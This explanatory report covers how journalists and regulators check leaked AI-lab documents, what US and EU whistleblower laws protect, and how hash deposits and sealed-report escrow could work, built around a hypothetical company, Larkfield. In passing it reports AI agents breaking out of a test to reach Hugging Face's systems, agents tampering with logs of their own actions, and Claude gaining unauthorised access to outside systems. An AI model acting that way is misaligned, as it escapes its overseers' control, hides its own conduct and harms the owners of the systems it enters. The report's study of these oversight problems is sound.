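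An expert would also ask how the testers got their score. If the test reported in the system card allowed ten minutes for each exercise and the internal run allowed an hour, both figures could be correct, and the story would be about which one Larkfield chose to publish. Small inconsistencies need the same care. A score of 64% is impossible if the model attempts 40 exercises once each, since 25 correct is 62.5% and 26 is 65%, but it is possible if the testers averaged five attempts.

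The reporter has to ask people about the run number, the file's location and what happened on 3 June. The reporter asks the source who ran the test, who saw the result and what Larkfield said about it. The reporter also independently finds a former tester, who remembers a run that went over the limit and an argument about the time allowed. The reporter then asks Larkfield, "Did any internal run of version 5 solve more than 20 Lockpick exercises before release?" The question leaves out the figure of 26, which might appear in only one person's copy and so identify the source. It also covers any run, so the company can't avoid answering by disputing the details of one document.

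If Larkfield declines to comment, the story might put the remaining doubt like this:

> Two people with direct knowledge of the tests said that version 5 exceeded Larkfield's own limit before its release. An internal evaluation seen by this newspaper gives the same account. The newspaper could not establish who wrote the evaluation, and the higher score may reflect a longer time limit than the one used for the published results.

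The story doesn't depend on the evaluation, because two people support its main claim. If the former tester had remembered nothing, the newspaper would have only a document that fits the public record and one stranger who vouches for it, roughly what Newton had before he asked about colleagues.

### What a small newsroom can afford

Newton needed only a few questions, one upload and a favour from an engineer he knew to expose the delivery hoax. Checking the patient records took Lee a free account and two short programs, plus the skill to write them. A small newsroom that covers AI can find, ideally in advance, two or three former evaluators willing to read a page at short notice.

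Finding an independent second person is the slowest part and may take days of calls that lead nowhere. It makes sense to do the quick checks first, but they can also turn away genuine sources. Suppose a newsroom has 20 documents, two of them genuine, and an expert needs a day for each. It first asks every source for a ten-minute call, which four in five forgers and half of genuine sources refuse. About five documents remain, which saves 15 days of the expert's time, but the newsroom has lost one of its two true stories. It could keep some of the true stories it would otherwise lose by letting sources who refuse a call go through a lawyer instead.

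Even a specialist can't look into everything. Lee says he ignores most of the datasets he comes across, and that often nobody else reports on them either. A small newsroom with a promising document could share the work with a larger one that has lawyers and security staff. It should do so only if the source agrees, because every extra person who sees the file adds to the risk.

The newsroom could also publish a smaller story that doesn't rely on the leak. If Larkfield's system card for version 4 gave the time limit for each Lockpick exercise and the version 5 card leaves it out, the reporter can cite both public cards and ask the company why.

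## What whistleblower law protects and how it affects belief

The Larkfield tester could settle many doubts about the missing biology test by giving their name, answering questions and showing an official where the original checklist is. A forger would struggle to do any of these. But each step exposes the tester to retaliation, and whistleblower laws exist to reduce that risk. These laws mostly work by letting an employee sue after the company has punished them, so they can't stop Larkfield from firing anyone.

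### How protection changes what a report is worth

Protection should make anonymous reports more believable because it persuades more insiders to report but gives outside forgers, who have no job to lose, no added reason to forge. In the earlier example, a genuine memo about a true rumour and a forged memo each had a 5% chance of arriving, and receiving a memo raised the reporter's belief in the rumour from 10% to 18%. If protection tripled the chance of a genuine memo to 15%, receiving a memo would raise that belief from 10% to 31%.

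The effect on named reports is less clear. A tester who risks their career to speak is convincing partly because few people would do that for a claim they doubted. If speaking becomes safer, careless and spiteful people will also do it more often. In the earlier example, a named statement had a 2% chance of appearing if the rumour was true and a 0.05% chance if it was false, so it raised belief to 82%. Suppose protection increases these chances to 6% and 0.3%. A named statement would then raise belief only to 69%. But among 1,000 such rumours, true statements would rise from two to six, and false ones from less than one to about three. An official who can question each speaker and demand records should prefer protection.

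Stronger protection also makes silence more informative. Suppose five people would know if Larkfield had skipped the test, and a reader initially puts the probability that it did at 10%. If each person has a 2% chance of reporting a skipped test, hearing nothing lowers that probability only to about 9%. If each has a 30% chance, hearing nothing lowers it to about 2%. Strong protection therefore also benefits an honest company.

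Most of these laws use a "reasonable belief" standard, which protects people who had good grounds for a report even if it turns out to be wrong. Without this standard, only people certain of being right could safely report. A tester who passes on a forged memo could keep their protection if they had good reason to think it was genuine. Legal protection is therefore not evidence that a report is true.

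### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California law protects two groups. "Covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. All employees can report violations of the law, including SB 53 itself, under the state's older general whistleblower statute.

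Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

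The Larkfield tester could report a violation more easily than a danger, because the tester would not have to argue that anyone was likely to die. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If Larkfield is a large developer and its framework promises a biology test for every model, skipping the test may violate the law. An official could also check the report more easily, by comparing the published promise with the internal checklist.

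Under SB 53, covered employees can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The law does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. It also leaves out contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that they are an employee.

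Under SB 53, as published on FindLaw, large developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the reporter every month and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. Good faith is enough to use this channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. A tester who honestly reports a hunch could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if Larkfield identified and punished them. LawAI adds that the law does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the reporter, and that a channel open only to covered employees would narrow the list of suspects.

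An employee who sues must show that their report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can issue temporary orders before the case ends, and must consider whether the punishment is frightening other employees into silence.

The burden of proof matters because companies seldom admit to retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. The paper points out that almost nobody could prove the firing was retaliation.

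The state can also fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating. For the smallest company that counts as large, that is 0.002% of annual revenue. A lawsuit is a more serious threat, because the employee can claim damages and legal fees.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act does not protect staff from retaliation. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's Attorney General. But according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 removed that protection. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. An employee who relies on a summary of the original version could wrongly think the law protects them.

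The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a new office in the Department of Financial Services to let members of the public report critical safety incidents. A report must give the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved a model the company was using internally. The office must review reports from developers, but it "may" review those from the public. If chatbot-written reports fill the public inbox, the office could lawfully leave a genuine tip unread.

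These reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, which should stop Larkfield from getting a copy through a records request. But if Larkfield identified the tester another way, the tester would have no claim under the RAISE Act.

The tester would then have to rely on New York's general whistleblower law, which the amended Act leaves intact. LawAI describes that law as broader than California's. It covers contractors as well as employees and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is to one person. Removing the special section therefore did less damage than the same change would have in California.

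Both states' AI laws could also face a federal challenge. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that an executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and that the White House wants Congress to override such laws. Cooley advises companies to keep complying until Congress or a court acts. Testers have another reason to hesitate before giving their names, because they might lose the protection.

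### The EU Whistleblower Directive and the AI Act

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive sets minimum rules that each member state writes into its own law. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Directive to breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. Before that date, someone who used the European Commission's reporting tool could rely on the Directive only if their report also concerned a subject the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

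The Directive protects many more people than SB 53 does. It covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, trainees, job applicants, former staff and people who work for contractors and suppliers. It also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report. LawAI points out that SB 53 has no such protection for relatives, although spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

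A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when they reported it. They can report a breach that has happened or is very likely to, so a tester in Dublin could report before the release. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. A missing biology test could therefore be a breach, though a regulator might accept a different test instead.

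The Directive can also protect a whistleblower who goes to the press. The whistleblower can tell an authority first, then go public if it takes no appropriate action, normally within three months. They can also go public immediately if they have good grounds to believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the problem. If Larkfield is releasing the model on Friday, three months is too long, so the tester would have to go public immediately and hope that a court later agreed that the grounds were good.

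Two other rules help a reporter hand over originals. A reporter with reasonable grounds to think a disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement. They are also not liable for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime, such as hacking. If the company then punishes them, it has to prove that it had a good reason.

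Authorities must keep the reporter's identity confidential, but each country decides whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports. Someone who reports anonymously is still protected if the company later identifies them. The Directive also requires countries to penalise people who knowingly report false information.

All of this depends on national law and courts. An engineer employed by a US company in San Francisco could report to the EU's AI Office, but would probably struggle to use the Directive against that employer.

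### The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act

No federal law protects AI staff specifically. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an OpenAI employee had warned the government before the company's model broke out of a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee. The law protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", but protections for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud.

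Six senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), known as S. 1792, on 15 May 2025. It would cover employees and independent contractors, including former ones. Under the U.S. Senate text, they could report three things:

- a violation of federal law related to AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security
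- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

Under the bill, employees could go to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress, a manager or a colleague with the power to act. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could take the case to a jury if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. A successful claim would bring reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first. The bill does not mention the press, awards, anonymity or false reports.

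Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to amend it. Their best criticism is that the words "failure to appropriately respond" would require the tester to show both that the danger was real and that Larkfield had handled it badly. Larkfield could point to almost any response, such as a quick substitute test, and argue that the bill did not apply. They also note that the bill covers violations of federal law but not state law. Skipping the biology test might violate SB 53 but no federal statute, and the tester would then have to argue about danger after all.

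Gitau and colleagues also found a gap for outside evaluators. A researcher at an organisation such as METR may see that a developer has published only its better test results. The bill might not protect that researcher against the developer, because the researcher works for the evaluator. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

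S. 1792 went to the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee, and Jay Obernolte sponsored a companion bill in the House, H.R. 3460. In June 2025, more than 20 public interest groups urged Congress to pass the bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025). A year later, two of the Senate bill's sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always tries to pass. In August, Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of a vote. At the start of that month, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows selected AI bills, listed only one as enacted, the 2025 TAKE IT DOWN Act.

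The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. In September, LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relayed a Semafor report that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill, largely because of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Newsroom America noted that a Senate bill to expand whistleblower protections for contractors was on the House's list for 30 November.

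Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next one. Democrats will take over the majority in January, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026).

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Directive | S. 1792 (US bill) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
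| Status | In force | In force from January 2027 | Covers the AI Act from August 2026 | Lapses in January 2027 unless passed |
| Who has protection | Safety staff; other employees if they report a violation | Nobody | Staff, contractors, shareholders, applicants, former staff, relatives | Employees and independent contractors, current and former |
| What they can report | Catastrophic dangers, legal violations | Critical safety incidents, without protection | Breaches of the AI Act | Federal violations, badly handled dangers, security lapses |
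| To whom | Attorney General, federal authority, managers | New state office | Employer, national authorities, EU bodies | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
| Standard of belief | Reasonable cause | None | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable belief |
| Reports to the press | Not covered | Not covered | Covered on conditions | Not covered |
| Anonymity | Internal channel at large developers | Not mentioned | Identity confidential; countries decide whether to accept anonymous reports | Not mentioned |
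| Remedies | Damages, court orders, legal fees | None | Set by each country | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
| Penalty for knowingly false reports | None in the section | None mentioned | Required, set by each country | None in the bill |

Even where the last row is blank, an American who knowingly files a false report has no protection, because they have no reasonable belief that it is true. A separate federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give federal officials a false statement or document about an important matter. The frightened tester in the earlier example, who asks a chatbot to recreate a genuine record, could commit this crime by handing the fake memo to a federal investigator as if it were the original, even though the missing test is real.

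### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left his job as a researcher at OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he risked losing nearly $2 million of vested equity. After press coverage, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity, and it released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. Sayidali and colleagues think that the publicity helped him and that the law offered very little protection.

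SB 53 now bars frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. The law protects reports to officials and managers, so a company may still be able to ask employees not to share their concerns with anyone else. It might not have solved Kokotajlo's problem, because he wanted to be free to warn the public.

An older federal rule already limits these agreements. Rule 21F-17 of the SEC, the US financial regulator, bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to both private and listed companies. Gitau and colleagues want similar language in S. 1792, because an agreement can frighten people out of reporting even if no court would enforce it.

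These agreements also affect how a reporter should treat a lack of corroboration. If Brandt is free to talk and says nothing about the missing test, that is some evidence against the tester's story. It is much weaker evidence if Brandt has signed an agreement under which talking could mean losing years of equity.

Trade-secret law is a separate danger, because a release checklist or test result might count as a secret. Katyal argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that such secrecy keeps outsiders from examining algorithms, and proposes whistleblower protection as a counterweight. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Companies must mention this immunity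 in their confidentiality agreements, or they can't claim extra damages or legal fees from the employee in a trade-secret case.

The immunity makes it easier to give originals to people who can check them. The tester could show the checklist to a lawyer, who could take it to the Attorney General, and the Attorney General could compare it with Larkfield's own copy. But the immunity doesn't cover disclosures to the press, and it may not cover disclosures about dangers that aren't illegal. It also doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get the file, and it doesn't clearly prevent a claim for breach of contract.

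### Securities law and listed AI companies

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so a second set of whistleblower laws now applies to it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders, certain other frauds or a breach of SEC rules. The report can go to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a manager. Gitau and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has extended this protection to employees of a listed company's contractors, which might cover some outside evaluators whom S. 1792 leaves out.

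These laws concern what a company tells investors, and they cover safety only indirectly. Suppose Larkfield is publicly traded and states in its annual report that it tests whether each model can help with biological weapons. The tester could then report that the statement was misleading because one test was missing, though Larkfield might reply that no investor would care about it. If the annual report had never mentioned the tests, the tester would have a much weaker case.

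The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added awards for whistleblowers whose tips lead to sanctions of more than $1 million. The SEC pays them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. The Act also allows double back pay for retaliation, but only for people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only their manager has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, which gives them 180 days to complain to the Labor Department.

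Experience with Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that details of wording can defeat a protective law. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress closed that gap eight years after passing the law. Sarbanes-Oxley also made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against someone who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. This provision is narrower than one based on reasonable belief, because the word "truthful" may exclude honest mistakes.

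### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case and recorded details such as the whistleblower's job, motives and treatment. Where they lacked information about some cases, they gave a range.

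| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
| --- | --- |
| Worked for the organisation at fault | At least 90% |
| Had at least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Made their first report outside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their last report outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
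| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Suffered career damage | 43–57% |

A grudge is therefore weak evidence that a report is false. At least a third of these whistleblowers had one, and they appear on lists of people who exposed real wrongdoing. Only four sought anonymity, and all four got it at first, but investigators later identified two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner.

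Fear of retaliation weighed on at least 43% of the whistleblowers, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. A law against retaliation helps with the fear but does nothing about the doubt. Beri and Baker therefore recommend an office for AI whistleblowers that does more than protect them. In their ten recommendations, the office would:

- pay whistleblowers a large share of any fine, and make the fines large enough to deter violations
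- ban retaliation, and offer witness protection to people who receive threats of violence
- accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or a website, and guard the tipsters' identities against hackers
- have enough staff and money to process the tips
- publicise itself, earn insiders' trust and advise people who are unsure whether to report.

The sample has serious limits, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It contains only people who reported successfully, so it can't show how they differ from people who stayed silent or were ignored. It also favours famous cases. Anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous, which probably explains much of the low figure for anonymity, and retaliation may itself attract publicity. Nearly three-quarters of the cases are American. Even if the sample were perfectly representative, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere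 from about 39% to 73%. The study is good evidence that retaliation is common in well-known cases, but much weaker evidence about how often an AI engineer should expect it.

### Do awards invite false reports?

Offering whistleblowers a share of a large fine gives people a reason to report real wrongdoing, but also to fabricate it. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false tips matters less than how many succeed. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Companies still have a reason to obey the law as long as the SEC rarely punishes innocent ones.

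That addresses the worry about innocent companies, but not the worry about the SEC's time. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that 30 to 50 people sort these tips, which works out to roughly 500 to 830 tips per person each year. If chatbots multiplied the number of false tips by ten, the SEC might still punish nobody wrongly but take years to reach a genuine warning.

Cheap forgery can also make false tips profitable even if they rarely succeed. Suppose a forged tip has one chance in 10,000 of leading to a $10 million fine, of which the tipster would receive 20%. The forgery is then worth $200 on average, far more than it costs to have a chatbot write one. But anonymous tipsters who want an award still need a lawyer and must sign a form under penalty of perjury. An hour of a lawyer's time would probably cost more than $200, and few lawyers would risk their reputation by filing a hundred tips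 for a stranger. Before fining anyone, the SEC can also demand the original document from the company.

Awards might also weaken a report, because a tester who stands to gain a fortune looks less sincere. Coxon's warning was more convincing because he gave up shares to make it. Sincerity matters most when belief depends on the speaker's word. If the tester tells an official which checklist to request, its contents will be the same whatever the tester hopes to earn.

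The bigger problem with awards under current AI laws is that they would be too small. SB 53 caps penalties for developers at $1 million per violation, so an award of 10% to 30% of the penalty would be at most $300,000 per violation. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity. Awards that small are unlikely to attract many forgers with lawyers or persuade many engineers to risk their equity. Larger fines would make awards more useful and the lawyer and the perjury form more important.

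### Do narrow definitions leave out real dangers?

Critics of SB 53 have the opposite worry, that it protects too few reports. In San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said lawmakers had "winnowed" the protections down to certain people and certain threats. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition of a covered employee unprecedented.

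LawAI gives examples of risks that don't count as catastrophic. A risk of 49 deaths is too small, and a risk of hundreds of deaths doesn't count if they are spread over many separate incidents. If a person directs a model to carry out a cyberattack, the risk doesn't count as catastrophic on that ground, however large the attack. The tester also has to judge all this in advance, though even specialists find the technology's dangers hard to estimate.

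There are reasonable arguments for a narrow law. LawAI accepts that the people responsible for handling safety incidents are often best placed to judge the risks, so their reports should be better informed. A high threshold also discourages trivial complaints, which would take up the Attorney General's time. The law is also less narrow than it looks, because any employee can report a violation of SB 53, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework or to report an incident.

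That last argument works only if the company has promised something specific. If Larkfield wrote in its framework that it "may conduct biological testing where appropriate", skipping the test breaks no promise. The tester would have to argue that the danger was catastrophic, when they know only that nobody measured it. The threshold therefore gives the tester a reason to exaggerate, and an exaggerated report is easier for Larkfield to discredit.

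Under the federal standard of "substantial and specific danger", the tester could make a claim that is closer to the truth. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have used this standard for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe. The danger must still be specific, which excludes vague fears. A tester who can name the version, the missing test and the people the model could harm would have a much better case than one who says only that the company is moving too fast.

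## Using records and escrow held by a regulator

A regulator can compare a leaked copy of Larkfield's release checklist with a record that Larkfield could not have changed after the leak, so it doesn't have to judge whether the copy looks real. Better forgeries don't defeat this check, because even a forger who imitates the company's style well can't alter a file that somebody else holds.

A regulator could get such a record in three ways. It could also hold insiders' own reports in escrow, meaning it would release them only on agreed conditions.

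| Design | What the regulator holds | What it can check | Status for AI companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to keep originals | Nothing until it asks | A leaked copy against the file the company hands over | In force for some records |
| Deposit of full documents | The documents | Any copy, even a photo or a retyped page | In force for a few reports and summaries |
| Deposit of hashes | Fingerprints of the documents | An exact copy, or an original that the company produces later | Hypothetical |
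| Escrow of insiders' reports | Sealed reports from staff | Whether several insiders report the same thing | Run by non-profits; only a proposal for regulators |

A duty to keep originals costs little, but the company holds the only official copy. If Larkfield changed a line of the checklist on 16 May, the regulator would have two versions and no easy way to tell which came first. Penalties help, and falsifying a record to obstruct a US federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison. American brokers must also keep certain records in a form that nobody can overwrite, or log every change.

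Depositing full documents gives the regulator the most evidence, because an official can compare the filed checklist with the tester's blurry photo. Businesses already do something similar with software. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes developers who leave a program's source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the developer goes bankrupt. But a store of every AI company's safety documents would be very attractive to thieves.

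### How hash deposits would work

Depositing only hashes avoids most of that danger. The scheme below is hypothetical, and no AI law in California, New York or the EU requires it.

1. Every midnight, Larkfield's document system calculates the hash of each safety report that staff created or changed that day.
2. It sends the hashes to the regulator, which records the time. The reports stay at Larkfield.
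3. Months later, the tester brings the regulator a copy of the checklist file.
4. The regulator calculates the copy's hash and looks for it in the daily lists.

If the hash is on the list for 14 May, Larkfield had that exact file by the end of 14 May. This is much stronger evidence than a hash the tester publishes, because the list came from Larkfield. A forger would have had to put the fake into Larkfield's document system before midnight. A match still doesn't show that the contents are true, because an employee could have planted a fake, and an honest employee could have filed a report that was wrong.

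A mismatch is only weak evidence of forgery. A photo of the checklist has a different hash from the file, and so does a PDF made from it, a copy with one corrected typo, or a version that Larkfield worded differently for each reader. If 30% of genuine leaks arrive as unaltered files and no forgery matches, a mismatch has a likelihood ratio of 0.7, which lowers the probability that the document is genuine from 50% to only 41%.

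The deposit is more useful when the regulator asks Larkfield for the original. The tester can report, without copying anything, that the 4.2 release checklist was on the release team's drive on 14 May. The regulator then demands the checklist, hashes the file Larkfield hands over and checks whether the hash is on the list for 14 May. If somebody edited the checklist on 16 May, the edited file's hash won't be on that list, and the regulator can insist on the earlier version.

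Hashing once a day would be too slow for some records. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI's agents ran a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. If an agent rewrites a log at noon, a midnight deposit preserves the rewritten version. The company would have to hash such logs every few minutes, on a system that the agents can't reach.

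### Why the hashes need random data

A hash hides a report well only if the report is too long and unpredictable to guess. Suppose a Larkfield file contains only the line "Version 5 solved 26 of 40 Lockpick exercises." A competitor who steals the list of hashes can write the same sentence with every score from 0 to 40, calculate the 41 hashes and see which one is on the list.

Larkfield can prevent this by adding a long random number to each file before hashing it. The competitor would then have to guess the number as well, which is practically impossible. But the regulator also needs the number to check the tester's copy. If Larkfield kept the only record of these numbers, it could claim to have lost the one the regulator needed. It should therefore send them to the regulator, or to a second custodian who releases them when the regulator opens a case. If a day's list has 1,024 reports, the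 regulator would try the tester's copy with each number, which takes a laptop less than a second.

### Proving one deposit among 1,024

Larkfield could also deposit a single hash for the whole day by using a Merkle tree. The system pairs up the 1,024 hashes and hashes each pair together, which leaves 512, then repeats the process. After ten rounds one hash is left, called the root, which changes if any report is changed.

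A toy version of the proof uses four reports with the fingerprints 12, 45, 83 and 30. Combining two numbers means tripling the left one, adding the right one and keeping the last two digits.

- 12 and 45 give 81.
- 83 and 30 give 279, so 79.
- 81 and 79 give 322, so the root is 22.

Larkfield deposits only the 22. To prove later that the third report was in the set, somebody supplies the report and two other numbers, 30 and 81. The regulator combines the report's fingerprint, 83, with 30 to get 79, and combines 81 with 79 to get 22, which matches. If someone had edited the report so that its fingerprint became 84, the result would be 25. (Real hashes are far longer and far harder to cheat than this sum.)

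A set of four reports needs two extra hashes, and each doubling of the set adds one more, so a set of 1,024 needs ten. These hashes reveal nothing about the other reports if Larkfield has added random data to each report.

However, somebody has to supply those ten hashes. Larkfield's system could attach them and the random number to each file as a receipt, but an insider who took the file would also need the receipt. If the regulator holds the complete list, insiders don't need receipts, but the regulator has more data to protect. Publishing the root is safe and would stop the regulator from quietly replacing it. Web browsers already rely on public logs built this way to catch fraudulent security certificates.

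### Documents that nobody writes or deposits

The main gap in all three record designs is that Larkfield may never create or deposit the damaging document. Osei could announce the decision aloud and ask the team not to write it down. Somebody could file the checklist as a "planning note" instead of a safety report. Record-keeping rules may even encourage this. Since 2021, US regulators have fined banks and brokers billions of dollars because their staff discussed business on messaging apps that the firms did not archive.

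Baker and colleagues make the same distinction for checking international AI agreements. A state has to confirm that the computing a rival declares follows the rules, and separately that the rival isn't hiding any. Hashes help only with what a company declares. For countries that refuse to cooperate with checks, Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can presume that a refusal indicates a violation, and they add that a treaty could make the refusal itself a violation.

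A similar rule could narrow the gap at AI companies. The law could require a signed record for every release, stating whether the company had run its biology test, on which version and when. If Larkfield filed nothing, the regulator would notice the missing entry without a tip. To hide the skipped test, Larkfield would have to file a false record, which the tester could contradict.

Records held by a regulator work for a biology test because everyone knows roughly what the record should contain. They work less well for the danger that people lose control of an AI system. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. She thinks the science isn't yet advanced enough to justify talk of "auditing". A regulator could still prove that a risk report was the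 original, but not that it measured the right thing.

Even an honest company can fail to find its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its models' cybersecurity tests and in July disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. A deposit would have proved that nobody had since altered the January transcript, but someone would still have had to examine it to find the incident.

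### Reports that stay sealed until another matches

If Osei announced the decision aloud and nobody recorded it, the only evidence is the memories of the people who were there. Each of them may be willing to support a colleague's report but not to make the first one. Ayres and Unkovic designed allegation escrow for this situation, with sexual harassment as their main example. A victim gives an allegation to an escrow agent, who keeps it sealed until somebody else makes an allegation against the same person, then forwards them together. People who deposit an allegation don't know whether theirs is the first.

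This secrecy also makes matching reports more believable. Someone with a chatbot can imitate a published accusation in seconds. Later accusers can't copy details from a sealed one, so two reports with the same unusual detail are strong evidence unless the reporters colluded.

Ayres and Unkovic tested the idea in a simulation of harassment by professors, using inputs based on informal guesses from colleagues and students. Without the escrow, each victim had a 10% chance of complaining alone. When the escrow was available, 5% of the victims who would have complained alone used it instead, as did 15% of those who would have stayed silent. On average, a harassing professor's chance of facing an investigation rose from 27.3% to 31.2%. But for professors with only one victim, it fell from 10% to 9.5%, because some victims who would have complained alone left a report in escrow, and there was no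 other victim whose report could match it.

Callisto, an American non-profit, runs a matching system for survivors of sexual assault. A survivor enters something that identifies the attacker, such as a phone number or social media account. If another survivor enters the same person, a lawyer contacts each of them separately to discuss their options. In a design that Callisto's engineers published in 2018, encryption keeps the reports locked until two of them identify the same person. Each report contributes one point on a hidden line, and the key that unlocks the reports is the height at which the line starts. If the points are (2, 54) and (5, 75), the line rises by 7 at each step, so it starts at 40, which is the key. A single point is consistent with any starting height, so one report isn't enough to find the key.

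Psst, which Amber Scorah co-founded, offers technology workers a "digital safe" based on a similar idea. A worker can leave a concern there and have Psst's lawyers take it up if others raise related ones.

Matching reports is harder for AI safety than for assault. Two survivors can name the same man, but one Larkfield employee might report "no biology test on 4.2" and another "release checklist altered in May". Software that looks for identical labels would miss the connection. A lawyer would see it, but would have to read reports that the employees wanted to keep sealed. Ayres and Unkovic also warn against matching a grave allegation with a trivial one, because the person who made the grave one is then effectively alone.

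### Escrow when only five people know

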